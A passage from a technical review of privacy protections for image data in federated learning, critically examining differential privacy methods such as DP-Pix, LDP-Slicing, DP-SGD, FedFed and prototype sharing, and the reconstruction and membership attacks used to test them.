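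That conclusion depended on the strength of the attack. In *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2022), Mislav Balunović and colleagues at ETH Zurich ignored the layer that Soteria defends and matched only the unaltered gradients. Their attack recovered recognisable CIFAR-10 photos. The inequality remained true, but it did not limit this attack, so "provable defence" was too broad a description.

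### The dispute over distilled data

In 2022, Tian Dong, Bo Zhao and Lingjuan Lyu argued in *Privacy for Free* that dataset distillation protects the original data as a side effect of compressing it. They supported this with a mathematical analysis of one distillation technique and tests in which models trained on distilled images resisted membership inference. The paper won an outstanding paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

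Nicholas Carlini, Vitaly Feldman and Milad Nasr published a rebuttal the same year. They found major flaws in the paper's analysis and experiments, and concluded that it gave no statistically significant evidence of better privacy than a naive baseline. They added that DP-SGD was more accurate in previously published results and had a provably lower rate of successful membership attacks.

Distillation shrinks the dataset, so distilled images should be compared with a small set of real ones. A model trained on 100 real CIFAR-10 photos picked at random would reveal nothing about the other 49,900, so resistance to most membership tests is not unique to distilled images. With 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single image, which makes statistical significance hard to achieve at such low rates. The rebuttal removed the evidence for the claim without demonstrating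 that distilled images leak.

*Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks distilled datasets whose owner publishes them but keeps the original photos and the model private. Many recent distillation methods optimise the synthetic images so that a model trained on them passes through nearly the same weights as one trained on the real data. The more closely the weights match, the more the images reveal about the private model. In one result the paper cites, a CIFAR-10 model reached 85.5% accuracy when trained on 10,000 distilled images, compared with 84.8% when trained on all 50,000 real photos.

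Their attacker has similar public data and proceeds in three stages.

1. The attacker distils public data with many combinations of distillation algorithm and network design, trains a model on each result and records how its error falls during training. A classifier learns to recognise the combination from the error curve. Applied to the curve for the published set, it predicts which combination the owner used.
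2. The attacker trains a local copy of the owner's model on the published images. A second classifier uses the outputs of the copy's hidden and final layers to judge whether a given photo was in the original dataset.
3. A pair of diffusion models, trained on the public data and guided by the local copy, generates images meant to resemble the originals.

Chen and colleagues report that the first stage accurately identified both the algorithm and the network design, and that the attacker could then infer membership and recover sensitive samples. The evidence for recovery is weaker than that claim suggests. They count a generated image as a recovered member if the owner's model assigns it to the intended class. They also measure its distance to real images, but treat a small distance as a sign that the image represents its class well. A diffusion model trained only on public cat photos could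 produce new cats that pass the first test, even if the distilled set leaked nothing. Showing that particular photos leaked would require close matches to photos in the private set and a comparison with images generated without the distilled data.

In a federation, the attacker would usually not need the first stage, because the server and clients already know the distillation method and the network. Sometimes a leak is visible without any attack. For example, FedDM's distilled images scored 30 decibels when compared with real photos.

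## Differential privacy: protection and cost

Differential privacy limits leakage under every attack, a guarantee that InstaHide, NeuraCrypt and Soteria lack. A federation can add the necessary noise to the images, to the model updates, or during the training of a generator whose synthetic images the clients then share. A client that adds noise to its images before they leave the device does not have to trust anyone else, but this option usually reduces accuracy the most.

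### Noise on block averages: DP-Pix

*Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy* (Fan, 2018) was the first attempt to give individual published images a differential privacy guarantee. Its method, DP-Pix, sets the amount of noise to protect differences of at most m pixels between images. It first averages the pixels in blocks, which reduces the noise needed by a factor of 256 for blocks of 16 × 16 pixels. Larger blocks lose more detail, but in most of Fan's tests at ε = 0.5 they brought the noised image closer to the original, because the reduction in noise outweighed the lost detail.

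The owner of the images chooses m to fit what needs protection. Fan estimated that a pedestrian in a street-camera picture occupies about 360 pixels, and the eye region of a small portrait about 120. The experiments used m = 16 by default, which is too small to cover either.

Fan then tested whether an attacker's neural network could identify people from the noised pictures. Fan used portraits of 40 people, with eight photos of each to train the network and two to test it. Reilly and Fan, in *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation*, later ran the same kind of attack with smaller blocks.

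| ε | People identified, 16 × 16 blocks (Fan) | People identified, 4 × 4 blocks (Reilly and Fan) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.75% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 43.75% | 68% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 68% |
| 5 | – | 83% |
| 10 | – | 81% |

The attack failed at ε = 0.1, where Fan's 3.75% means three correct answers on 80 test photos. Guessing would give two (2.5%), and the same blocks without noise gave 96%. At ε = 1, the attack mostly succeeded. Experts consider that value strong when it covers a whole person, but here it covers 16 pixels. A portrait in this collection has 10,304 pixels, or 644 groups of 16, so the guarantee for the whole picture is about ε = 64 when each group has ε = 0.1, and ε = 644 when each group has ε = 1. The overview of DP-Pix in Liu's paper states that the method prevents re-identification even at high ε, which does not fit these figures.

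The attack's failure at ε = 0.1 may be partly due to its small training set. The noise had a standard deviation of about 225 on a scale of 255, so a network would need many examples to learn anything, and the attack used only 320 training photos. An attacker with clear photos of the 40 people could make thousands of noised copies of each to train on.

DP-Pix reduces accuracy even when ε is large. Reilly and Fan used software to estimate gaze direction from eye images obfuscated with DP-Pix. The error was between 4.3 and 5.8 degrees for every ε from 0.01 to 10, because pixelation had already removed the detail that the software needed.

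They also tested a method called Snow, which turns a random share of the pixels grey. Snow satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ equal to the share of pixels left unchanged. With δ = 0.8, an iris scanner matched 10% of the altered eye images to the right person. After a filter replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, the scanner matched 77%. Later processing cannot weaken a differential privacy guarantee, but this one offered almost no protection to begin with, because a δ of 0.8 allows the method to publish any given pixel unchanged 80% of the time.

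### Flipping the bits of every pixel: LDP-Slicing

DP-Pix protects a few pixels by discarding most of the picture. *LDP-Slicing* (Cao, Li and He, 2026) is designed to keep the full resolution and apply local differential privacy to each pixel. The classical tool is randomised response, which reports the true value with some probability and a random other value otherwise. For a pixel with 256 possible values and ε = 1, it reports the true value only about 1% of the time. *LDP-Slicing* therefore splits the pixels into bits, which have only two possible values each.

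1. The client converts the photo into one brightness channel and two colour channels. From each value it subtracts the average of the surrounding 2 × 2 block, which removes the broad shapes that people use to recognise a face and keeps fine detail that neural networks can use.
2. It writes each pixel as 24 bits, eight per channel.
3. It flips each bit at random, with probability 1/(e^(ε_b) + 1), where ε_b is the budget of that bit. The 24 budgets add up to ε for the pixel.
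4. It reassembles the bits into an ordinary image.

Splitting the budget evenly would waste much of it on bits that barely matter. Cao and colleagues instead divide it in proportion to √W, where W is a weight that doubles with each more significant bit and is four times higher for brightness than for colour. With a total budget of 20, the top brightness bit gets 3.1 and flips 4% of the time, while the lowest gets 0.28 and flips 43% of the time. On AgeDB-30, a set of face pairs with large age differences, this split raised accuracy from 89.8% to 96.7%.

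The table shows the accuracy of a face recogniser trained on the altered images. In each test, the recogniser decides whether two photos show the same person, so guessing gives 50%. The last column is the privacy budget per pixel multiplied by 12,544, the number of pixels in a 112 × 112 photo.

| ε per pixel | Top brightness bit flips | Accuracy on LFW (celebrity faces) | Accuracy on AgeDB-30 | ε for the whole photo |
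|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 52.9% | 51.0% | 12,544 |
| 5.2 | 31% | 89.3% | 68.9% | about 65,200 |
| 12 | 13% | 99.3% | 93.7% | about 150,500 |
| 20 | 4% | 99.75% | 96.7% | about 250,900 |
| no alteration | – | 99.77% | 97.9% | – |

Cao and colleagues use ε = 20 by default. This setting barely reduces accuracy, and the perturbed images look like noise, with a PSNR of 7.6 decibels against the originals.

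### Why a budget per pixel says little about the person

Cao and colleagues derive a limit on how well an attacker can tell whether an altered image and a public photo show the same person. The attacker's advantage over guessing is at most ½ · tanh(ε/2), and the highest possible advantage is 0.5. With ε = 20 the limit is 0.499999998, which allows an attacker to be right almost every time. Even that limit applies only to an attacker who is telling two values of one pixel apart. For two whole photos, the formula would need the ε from the table's last column.

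The guarantee for a single pixel of the original photo is also weaker than a budget of 20 implies, because the proof starts from the image after the first step, which mixes pixels. Changing one original pixel changes the average of its 2 × 2 block and therefore all four values in the block. The client releases each value with a budget of 20, so by composition the budget for the original pixel can reach 80.

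With totals this large, an attacker who has two candidate photos can often tell which one was shared. The attacker takes a majority vote over the pixels where the photos' top brightness bits differ after the first step. Suppose they differ at only 1% of pixels, or 125 places. At ε = 20, each of those bits is wrong 4% of the time, and the vote picks the wrong photo with a probability below 10⁻⁴⁹. At ε = 1 per pixel, where the face recogniser was close to guessing, the attacker needs more places. If the top bits differ at half of the pixels, the vote is wrong about 3 times in 10 billion. The recogniser has a harder task because it must match a different photo of the same person, whereas someone testing for membership has the photo itself.

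Cao and colleagues acknowledge that composing the budget over all pixels gives only a loose guarantee for the whole image. But they argue that identity depends on contours and textures, which independent flips at every pixel break up, and they report that the attacks they tried failed. A two-stage network trained with full knowledge of the method did not recover recognisable faces at the stricter settings. A network trained on pairs of original and altered photos produced heavily distorted results even at ε = 58. An attack built on StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces, recovered some facial features from three rival methods but not from LDP-Slicing. A classifier trained to link altered images to clear photos of the same person had an advantage of 4.5 percentage points on LFW, compared with 12.6 to 19.8 for the rivals.

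These results are evidence that the altered images are hard to turn back into pictures of faces. However, the linking test is much weaker than an attack that uses the face recogniser itself. An attacker who knows the method can apply it to the clear photo and then give both altered images to the recogniser, which is right 99.75% of the time on LFW according to the accuracy table. This would give the attacker an advantage of almost 50 points, compared with 4.5 in the linking test. A scheme that lets a server recognise people from their images cannot also stop it from linking the images to them.

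The same confusion of units affects a comparison with DP-SGD. Cao and colleagues plot both methods against the same ε and find that LDP-Slicing is more accurate on CIFAR-10 at every budget up to 12. But DP-SGD's ε covers a whole image, while LDP-Slicing's covers one of the image's 1,024 pixels. LDP-Slicing reaches 80.4% accuracy at ε = 20 per pixel, which is about 20,500 per image.

Zhao and colleagues got much worse results from such methods when they compared them with FedPix. They tested DP-Pix, LDP-Slicing, DP-GLOW (which adds noise to a generative model's internal code for the image) and a compression method called DeepFixCX, using six noise levels for the differentially private methods. All stayed below 36% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and DP-Pix reached at most 35%. Differences in training may explain the gap from Cao and colleagues' 80.4%. Cao and colleagues trained a 56-layer network for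 250 passes over the data, while the FedPix experiments used a small network and by default stopped once a round improved accuracy by less than one point. The noise levels may also have differed, since the FedPix team did not match the methods' privacy budgets. The 36% ceiling therefore applies only to the configurations tested, and the 80.4% result came with very little formal protection for the image.

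### Noise on the gradients: DP-SGD

Noise reduces accuracy less when it only has to hide one image's contribution to a total, rather than the image itself. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) built on this and introduced the form of DP-SGD that most later work uses. Each training step works as follows.

1. The trainer picks a random batch, including each image with a small probability q.
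2. It computes a separate gradient g for every image in the batch and shortens any that is longer than a chosen length C, g ← g · min(1, C/‖g‖).
3. It adds up the shortened gradients and adds normal noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
4. It divides by the expected batch size and updates the model with the result.

Adding or removing one image can change the sum by at most C, so the sensitivity is known whatever the image shows. A single step that used every image would be an ordinary Gaussian mechanism with a sensitivity-to-noise ratio of 1/σ. Choosing batches at random makes the guarantee much stronger, because any given image is absent from most steps and the attacker doesn't know which ones.

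A standard approximation for the total privacy loss over T steps is μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)), where μ is the measure of privacy loss in Gaussian differential privacy. With 50,000 photos, batches of about 4,000 (q = 0.08), 1,000 steps and σ = 2, μ is about 1.35, which corresponds to ε ≈ 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If every step used all the photos with the same σ, μ would be 15.8 and ε about 190.

Differential privacy now reduces accuracy less than it once did. InstaHide's designers compared their scheme with a DP-SGD result of 72% on CIFAR-10. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reports 81.4% at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ without any outside data, using a larger network and very large batches. LDP-Slicing's accuracy is about the same, but its ε for the whole image is 20,500. With a model first trained on other images, the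 2022 paper reports 83.8% on ImageNet at ε = 0.5.

Training first on public images helps because the private data are then needed only to adjust a model that already recognises shapes and textures. Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini questioned this practice in 2022, arguing that images scraped from the web may contain private material and that standard test sets resemble the public data too closely to show how well the method would work in sensitive fields such as medicine.

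DP-SGD needs a party that sees the raw images and adds the noise. In a federation, each hospital can do this for its own patients, so the server receives only noised updates and the guarantee also holds against the server. However, each hospital then has to hide a patient among only its own images instead of all the federation's images.

### Hiding a whole client

Client-level differential privacy covers all of a client's data together, because a guarantee for each image does not protect a phone owner who contributes a thousand photos. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) added this to federated averaging. Each client trains as usual and shortens its whole update to a length of at most S before sending it. The server sums the updates and adds noise scaled to S. In the paper's experiments, with enough users, the guarantee required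 more computation but hardly reduced accuracy.

The number of clients matters because the noise stays the same size while the sum of the updates grows. Suppose the model has a million weights and the noise on the sum has standard deviation S for each weight. After the server divides by the number of clients, n, the noise on each weight has standard deviation S/n, and the noise over all the weights has a length of about 1,000 · S/n. With 10,000 phones in the round, this length is 0.1 S, while the average update can be as long as S. With ten hospitals it is 100 S, at least 100 times the length of the average update. A federation of ten hospitals can therefore promise useful protection to each patient but not to each hospital.

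Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the best-known deployment of differential privacy in federated learning. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than twenty models trained on people's phones are in use with a privacy guarantee for each device, and that all future neural language models in the keyboard will need one. Phones join training when they are idle and charging, so the server cannot pick them at random as DP-SGD requires. The team therefore used DP-FTRL, which correlates the noise across rounds so that much of it cancels out in the running total of model updates.

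The keyboard models have guarantees of ρ between 0.2 and 2, where ρ equals μ²/2 for normal noise. A standard conversion turns this into an ε of roughly 4.5 to 16 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, within the range of 1 to 20 that Near and Darais describe as common in deployed systems. These models predict words, so they don't show how much accuracy an image model would lose under the same guarantee. The server adds the noise in this design, so the guarantee protects people from anyone who sees the models but not from the server. Two of the models also used secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates from the server.

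If each client adds enough noise to protect its update on its own, the clients don't have to trust the server, but the total contains the noise of all n clients. The malicious-server attack by You and colleagues recovered photos from clients that were supposedly protected this way, but the clients' noise was far too weak for the stated ε.

### Synthetic images from a private generator

Federations with non-IID data want images that clients can train on, which noised updates do not provide. A client or the whole federation can instead train an image generator with DP-SGD. Later processing cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, so the generator can produce any number of images, and anyone can share or publish them without further loss of privacy. The labels are also protected if the generator learned them under the same guarantee.

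The differential privacy guarantee comes from the noise added during training, not from the images being synthetic. In 2023, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues extracted near-copies of individual training photos from diffusion models trained without differential privacy (*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*).

Generators are harder to train under noise than classifiers because they have to learn an image's whole appearance, not just its class. In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023) used DP-SGD to fine-tune a diffusion model, already trained on ImageNet, on private images. At ε = 10, a classifier trained only on the synthetic CIFAR-10 images reached 88.0% accuracy on real ones, up from 51.0% for the best earlier method. On Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph tissue, the same approach gave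 91.1%, compared with 96.5% for training on the real images.

These results are much better than those for noising each photo, and the ε covers a whole image. They depend on starting from a good public model, so the objection by Tramèr and colleagues also applies here. They also came from pooled datasets of at least tens of thousands of private images. A clinic with a few hundred scans would have to add far more noise relative to what the generator can learn from those scans.

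### Does a very large ε still protect patients?

A low ε reduces accuracy most on small medical datasets, which has led some researchers to propose much larger values. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, trained models with DP-SGD on three collections and compared their accuracy with the risk that an attacker could reconstruct a training image. RadImageNet holds 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, HAM10000 holds 10,000 photos of skin lesions, and the liver collection has 131 CT scans. The first two rows give a correlation score that is 0% for random answers and 100% for perfect ones, and the other two give the overlap between the region the model marked and the correct one.

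| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε of a billion or more | No privacy | Highest possible reconstruction rate at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 65.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 71.8% | 0.04% |
| HAM10000 | 15.6% | 37.5% | 52.0% | 51.7% | 1.2% |
| Liver | 42.8% | 74.7% | 91.2% | 91.6% | 18% |
| Liver tumour | 1.0% | 3.0% | 29.7% | 28.4% | 18% |

At ε = 8, the privacy guarantee lowered performance by three points on the largest collection and made tumour detection useless on the smallest. Ziller and colleagues note that most medical AI products approved in the United States were trained on fewer than 1,000 examples, so the small collections in the bottom rows are closer to ordinary practice than the large one in the top row.

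The last column gives a mathematical limit on the success of an attacker who already has the target image among a set of candidates. At an ε of a billion (10⁹) or, on RadImageNet, a trillion (10¹²), that limit is 100%, which means no protection against such an attacker. The team also tested an attack in which the attacker can alter the model so that the gradient contains the image, but knows nothing about the images beyond facts such as their size. This attack recovered every image when training added no noise, and none at any ε in the table. Ziller and colleagues conclude that very large privacy budgets can make reconstruction impossible with a negligible loss of performance, and that using no differential privacy on sensitive data is negligent. The journal version, *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Nature Machine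 Intelligence*.

Ziller and colleagues base their argument on what a realistic attacker can do. Differential privacy usually assumes an attacker who already has the patient's image and only wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The researchers consider this attack to have very low practical relevance, because hospitals guard their data and patients probably worry more about someone reconstructing their scans. But if the images come from a cancer clinic, learning that a patient's scan was used reveals a diagnosis, and the attacker may be a second hospital, an insurer or anyone else who holds an earlier scan. At an ε of a billion, the formal guarantee places no limit on what such an attacker could learn.

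It is also uncertain whether reconstruction is possible. The noise added to a single gradient is small relative to the clipping length but large relative to each pixel. A 224 × 224 greyscale scan whose values are typically around 0.5 has a length of about 112. In the attack on RadImageNet at ε = 10¹², the noise multiplier σ was 0.054. Once the attacker rescales the scan to its normal brightness, the noise on each pixel therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.054 × 112 ≈ 6, six times the range from black to white. An attacker who does not know what scans look like cannot recover anything recognisable from that.

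Schwethelm and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the medical study, call it overly optimistic to assume that an attacker on image data doesn't know what typical images look like. Their attack uses a diffusion model, which has learned this. It reconstructed images closely when the ratio of signal to noise, 1/σ, was well above 20, and still recovered broad features at about 20. In the medical study's attack runs, the ratio was 18.5 for RadImageNet at ε = 10¹², 50 for HAM10000 at ε = 10⁹ and 185 for the liver scans at ε = 10⁹. An attacker with a diffusion model trained on similar skin photos would therefore probably reconstruct HAM10000 images well from gradients on which the simpler attack failed. The medical study also counted a reconstruction as a success only if its SSIM exceeded 0.8, a strict threshold for a score that agrees poorly with human judgement.

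Noor (2025) got a less reassuring result in simulated federations of hospitals, reported in the master's thesis *Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. Clients trained on small images, such as handwritten digits and tissue samples, and a malicious server added layers that copy images into the gradients. The recovered images became visibly worse only at extremely high noise levels, which also damaged the model. Image size may explain part of the difference, since the same σ leaves one-eighth as much noise on each pixel of a 28 × 28 image as on each pixel of a 224 × 224 one.

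Even with a large ε, the noise in these experiments made attacks harder, and on the larger collections it barely reduced model performance, which is a good reason to add it to model updates. But a large ε is not necessarily safe for shared images. The CIFAR-10 photo with noise of variance 0.15 has an ε of about 10,800, a hundred million times smaller than the trillion in the RadImageNet test, yet its signal-to-noise ratio is about 70 and a diffusion model can remove the noise. The trillion is the total privacy loss over a whole training run, whereas the noised photo reveals everything in a single release.

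## Sharing features instead of images

The noise needed for a privacy guarantee is proportional to the largest possible difference between two records, so a client that sends only a small part of each image can add less noise. A classifier may not need the rest, since a model that separates cats from trucks can ignore most of the background and lighting. In several schemes, clients therefore compute features from their images and share those instead.

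### How FedFed splits an image

FedFed, which Yang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, writes each photo x as the sum of two pictures of the same size,

x = x_r + x_s.

The client keeps x_r, a picture that looks almost exactly like the photo. It adds noise to the remainder, x_s, a faint pattern that carries the information about the label, and shares the result. The scheme has four steps.

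1. Each client trains a generator q and a classifier together. The generator draws a near-copy of the photo, x_r = q(x). The classifier sees only the remainder, x − q(x), and has to predict the label from it. Training minimises the classifier's error while limiting the remainder's length, ‖x − q(x)‖. The limit pushes whatever the classifier does not need into the near-copy.
2. The server averages the clients' generators and classifiers, as in FedAvg, and the clients repeat step 1 for 15 rounds.
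3. Each client computes the remainder of every photo, shortens it if it is too long, adds normal noise of variance 0.15 to every value and sends the result once, with its label.
4. The server pools the noised remainders and sends them to all the clients, which train the final model on them and on their own raw photos for up to 1,000 rounds.

Neural networks can use information in the remainder that people mostly can't see. A classifier trained on ordinary photos was about as accurate on the remainders alone as on full photos.

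Ideally, the two pictures would have no information in common. Yang and colleagues concede that some overlap is almost unavoidable, and they add the noise because the remainder can therefore still contain private detail.

### How much accuracy it gains

FedFed raised the accuracy of FedAvg on CIFAR-10 with ten clients from 79.35% to 92.34%, close to the 95.48% that the same network reached when trained on pooled data. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) later reran FedFed in *FedXDS* while testing their own scheme. In the table, a smaller α means the classes are spread less evenly among the clients.

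| CIFAR-10 setting | FedAvg, original test | FedFed, original test | FedAvg, second test | FedFed, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clients, α = 0.1 | 79.4% | 92.3% | 72.9% | 82.6% |
| 10 clients, α = 0.05 | 69.4% | 90.0% | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| 100 clients, α = 0.1 | 49.7% | 84.1% | 60.9% | 78.9% |

The second test used a smaller network and 200 rounds, which probably explains the lower scores for FedFed. The gains were smaller but still 10 to 18 points, so the benefit does not depend on one team's setup. The benefit shrinks when the clients' data are alike. At α = 1, FedAvg already reached 89.5% in the original tests, and FedFed raised this to 94.0%.

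Each client has to download and store remainders for every photo in the federation. For CIFAR-10, the remainders took up 586 megabytes, about 14 times the size of the classifier.

### The tests that Yang and colleagues ran

The team first tried a search-based reconstruction attack on the remainders without noise, assuming the attacker knows the model. The remainders leaked private content, which confirms that splitting the photo is not enough. The same attack failed when the team added noise. In a second attack, the attacker was one of the clients and used a generative model that drew on that client's own photos. This attack did better than the server's but did not recover the originals.

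In a membership test, the attacker trained a shadow model on the shared remainders and used it to judge the outputs of the global model. The attack's recall, or true-positive rate, was about the same with noise of variance 0.15 on the remainders as with noise of variance 0.3 on raw photos.

Recall is not very informative without a false-positive rate. The attack also targeted only the global model, which learns from the clients' raw photos as well as from the shared material, so its results cannot isolate what the remainders reveal.

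The comparison with raw photos is also odd because the attack results suggested that a raw photo needs only twice the noise variance for equal protection, while equal protection in the sense of differential privacy would require over 300 times. According to the paper, the near-copies scored 31.5 decibels PSNR against the photos. The remainder is exactly the difference between the two, so its average squared value is about 0.0007 and its length is √(3,072 × 0.0007) ≈ 1.5. A CIFAR-10 photo has a length of around 27, or 18 times as much, so it would need 18 times as much noise, which is over 300 times the variance.

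The length of 1.5 is a rough estimate. The paper also reports 18.9 decibels between the remainder and the photo, but a picture that faint would score only about 6, so the team may have rescaled some images before scoring them.

The paper also has readers guess which of three photos a noised remainder came from, which is hard to do by eye. The server has an easier task because it holds the generator and can compute each candidate photo's remainder. If the remainders have length 1 and those of different photos are unrelated, the best test between two candidates is wrong only about 3% of the time.

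Suppose the server instead tests whether one particular upload came from a given photo, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It would recognise a true match 30% of the time for remainders of length 1, and 78% of the time for length 1.5. Searching a class with 5,000 uploads requires a stricter threshold to keep the same overall false-alarm rate, which lowers the success rates to 0.6% and 12%. Noisy features protect people much better than raw photos with the same noise, on which such a test practically never fails, but they still expose some people.

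### What the guarantee amounts to

Yang and colleagues limit the remainder's length to a fraction ρ of the photo's length, but give no value for ρ. If the limit L is known, ε can be calculated from the exact condition for Gaussian noise. The sensitivity is 2L, because two remainders of length L can point in opposite directions, and the noise has a standard deviation of √0.15 ≈ 0.39.

| Longest allowed remainder | ε for one release, at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
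|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 14 |
| 1 | about 35 |
| 1.5 | about 62 |
| 2.7 (a tenth of a typical photo's length) | about 156 |

These values are far below the 10,800 for a raw photo with the same noise, so the split improves privacy, but they are still far above the range that experts consider protective. For the top row, the client would have to cut the remainder to under 2% of a typical photo's length.

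The paper's own proof cannot supply a number. It starts from a theorem about DP-SGD, which says that for some constant c, noise of σ = c · q · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / ε is enough, where q is the share of the data in each batch and T is the number of steps. Yang and colleagues set q to 1 and T to the number of communication rounds, R. They then drop the constants, which leaves

ε = ρ · √(R · ln(1/δ)) / σ.

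For a remainder of length 1 from a photo of length 27, ρ is 0.037. The formula gives ε ≈ 0.3 for one round and about 10 for 1,000 rounds. The exact ε is 35 in both cases, because the client draws the noise once and training on the same noised copy again reveals nothing new. The proof overstates the privacy loss from repeated rounds, and its missing constants make it understate the loss from the release itself.

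The proof does support the weaker claim that a short remainder needs less noise than a whole photo for the same ε. In the theorem, the noise grows with the square of the remainder's length, but in the derivation and the exact condition it grows in proportion to the length.

### What the noise does not cover

The proof also treats the near-copy as if the client had added infinite noise to it, because nobody else ever sees it. The near-copy itself stays on the device, but the photo it came from affects nearly everything else the client sends.

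During the first 15 rounds, the client trains the generator and classifier on its raw photos and uploads the updated weights. It then trains the final model to minimize the sum of its errors on raw local photos and shared remainders, and uploads ordinary updates for up to 1,000 rounds. The client adds no noise to any of these updates, so all the attacks on model updates still apply, and the federation as a whole has no finite ε, however short the remainders are.

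A federation could close this gap by training the generator and the classifier with DP-SGD and adding up the privacy losses of the updates and the remainders. Yang and colleagues did not test this, so their 92.34% accuracy is for a system whose updates have no protection.

### A later attack and a successor

In the supplement to the version of their paper published in 2025, Hoefler and colleagues also attacked FedFed, using a denoising network trained to turn shared material back into photos. The network recovered "a considerable amount" of the original images, though less than from noised raw photos. This contradicts the earlier finding that the noised remainders resist reconstruction, and the more capable attack is a likely reason.

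The finding has limits because the team was promoting a competing method and its supplement shows only example pictures for FedFed, without scores. The finding is also hard to reconcile with remainders of length 1.5, because noise of 0.39 would then leave a signal-to-noise ratio of about 4, and the diffusion attack of Schwethelm and colleagues had already stopped recovering originals at about 5. In the second test, the remainders were probably longer or the noise lighter. Either way, a guarantee that depends on a length limit is worth little until someone states and enforces the limit.

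Hoefler's team replaces the generator with a mask. The clients first train a model with FedAvg for about ten rounds. Each client then finds the pixels that matter most for the label using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a network and divides its output score among the input pixels. The client blanks out the less relevant pixels (70% by default), adds Gaussian noise and shares the result. On CIFAR-10 with ten clients at α = 0.1, the team's method reached 83.5%, compared with 82.6% for FedFed in the same test.

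They state their guarantee as metric privacy, in which the permitted leakage grows with the distance d between two images:

P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · P[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Their default ε of 20 is therefore per unit of distance. For two CIFAR-10 photos 13.9 apart, as in the earlier worked example, the exponent is 20 × 13.9 = 278.

Even this loose guarantee does not follow from their proof. They argue that masking never moves two images further apart, so the sensitivity is at most 1. Their calculation uses the same mask for both images, but in practice each image gets its own. Suppose two photos differ by 0.001 in a single value, and this change pushes another pixel, with value 0.9, below the cut-off. That pixel stays 0.9 in one output and becomes 0 in the other, so the outputs differ by at least 0.9, which is 900 times the difference between the photos.

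The normal noise causes a second problem, because the privacy loss grows roughly with the square of the distance between photos, not in proportion to it. At ε = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their rule gives a standard deviation of 0.24. Even without masking, the inequality then holds only for photos less than about 0.4 apart, which is under 1% of the brightness range per value. Any two photos that a person could distinguish are probably further apart.

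The guarantee therefore does not limit the two-candidate test. If two photos are 13.9 apart and their masks keep the same 30% of the pixels, the masked photos are still about 7.6 apart, and the best test is wrong with probability around 10⁻⁵⁵. In the team's experiments, masking lowered both the recall of a membership attack and the similarity of reconstructed images compared with noise alone, but this is evidence only about those attacks.

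### Class averages

Clients can also average features over many images before sending them. In *FedProto*, Tan, Long and colleagues (2021) have each client run its images through its own network and send one average feature per class, called a prototype:

C_j = (1/m) · Σ f(x), summed over the client's m images of class j.

The server averages the prototypes from all clients and returns them. Each client then trains on its own images, with a penalty when its prototypes differ from the shared ones. The clients never send weights or gradients, so there is no model update to invert. They can also use different network designs.

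Several teams have tried and failed to rebuild images or other client data from prototypes in related schemes. *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout* (2023) used an attack that had worked on gradients, and attributes the attack's failure to the small number of values in a prototype, the averaging and the network's hidden layers. *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes* (2024) searched for an image whose features matched a sample from a client's shared feature distribution, but the search produced shapeless noise. In *PROTEAN* (2025), a system for detecting network attacks, the attacker recovered only an average profile of each class.

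In all three cases the designers were testing their own schemes. The two image attacks, as described, did not use a strong data prior such as a diffusion model. Still, the attacks' failures are consistent with the fact that an average of 1,000 features does not determine any single one of them.

The protection disappears when a client has few images of a class. If m is 1, the prototype is that image's feature. Such cases are common with non-IID data. A clinic with only one patient who has a rare disease would send that patient's feature, labelled with the diagnosis. *Federated Semi-Supervised Learning with Prototypical Networks* (2022) acknowledges that attackers can invert activations. It suggests that clients add noise or withhold prototypes built from very few images, which are unreliable for training anyway.

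Adding noise works well for prototypes averaged over many images. If the client caps each feature vector's length at 1, replacing one of the m images moves the prototype by at most 2/m. Differential privacy with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ then requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.2/m on each number. With 512 numbers per feature vector and 100 images, the noise has a total length of about 0.27, while the prototype's length can be up to 1. With ten images, the noise has a length of about 2.7, which is much longer than the prototype.

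These figures are for one release, but clients in FedProto send new prototypes every round. 100 rounds would need ten times as much noise for the same total ε.

### Means and covariances

*No Fear of Heterogeneity* (Luo, Chen et al., 2021) compared models that clients had trained on non-IID data and found that the last layer, the classifier, differed most between them. Retraining only this layer on all clients' pooled data raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 58.6% to 64.7% at α = 0.1. Pooling real data would defeat the purpose of federated learning, so the paper's method, CCVR, retrains the classifier on artificial features instead.

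After training, each client sends the mean and covariance matrix of its features for every class. The server combines them into one normal distribution per class, draws artificial features from each and retrains the classifier on those. Luo and colleagues argue that this raises "no additional privacy concern", because clients don't send the features of individual images.

The mean and covariance of a class's features can reveal individual features when the class has few images. With one image, the mean is the feature. With two, the covariance matrix gives the difference between the two features up to its sign, and together with the mean this determines both features exactly. With three, the features are determined except for one unknown angle.

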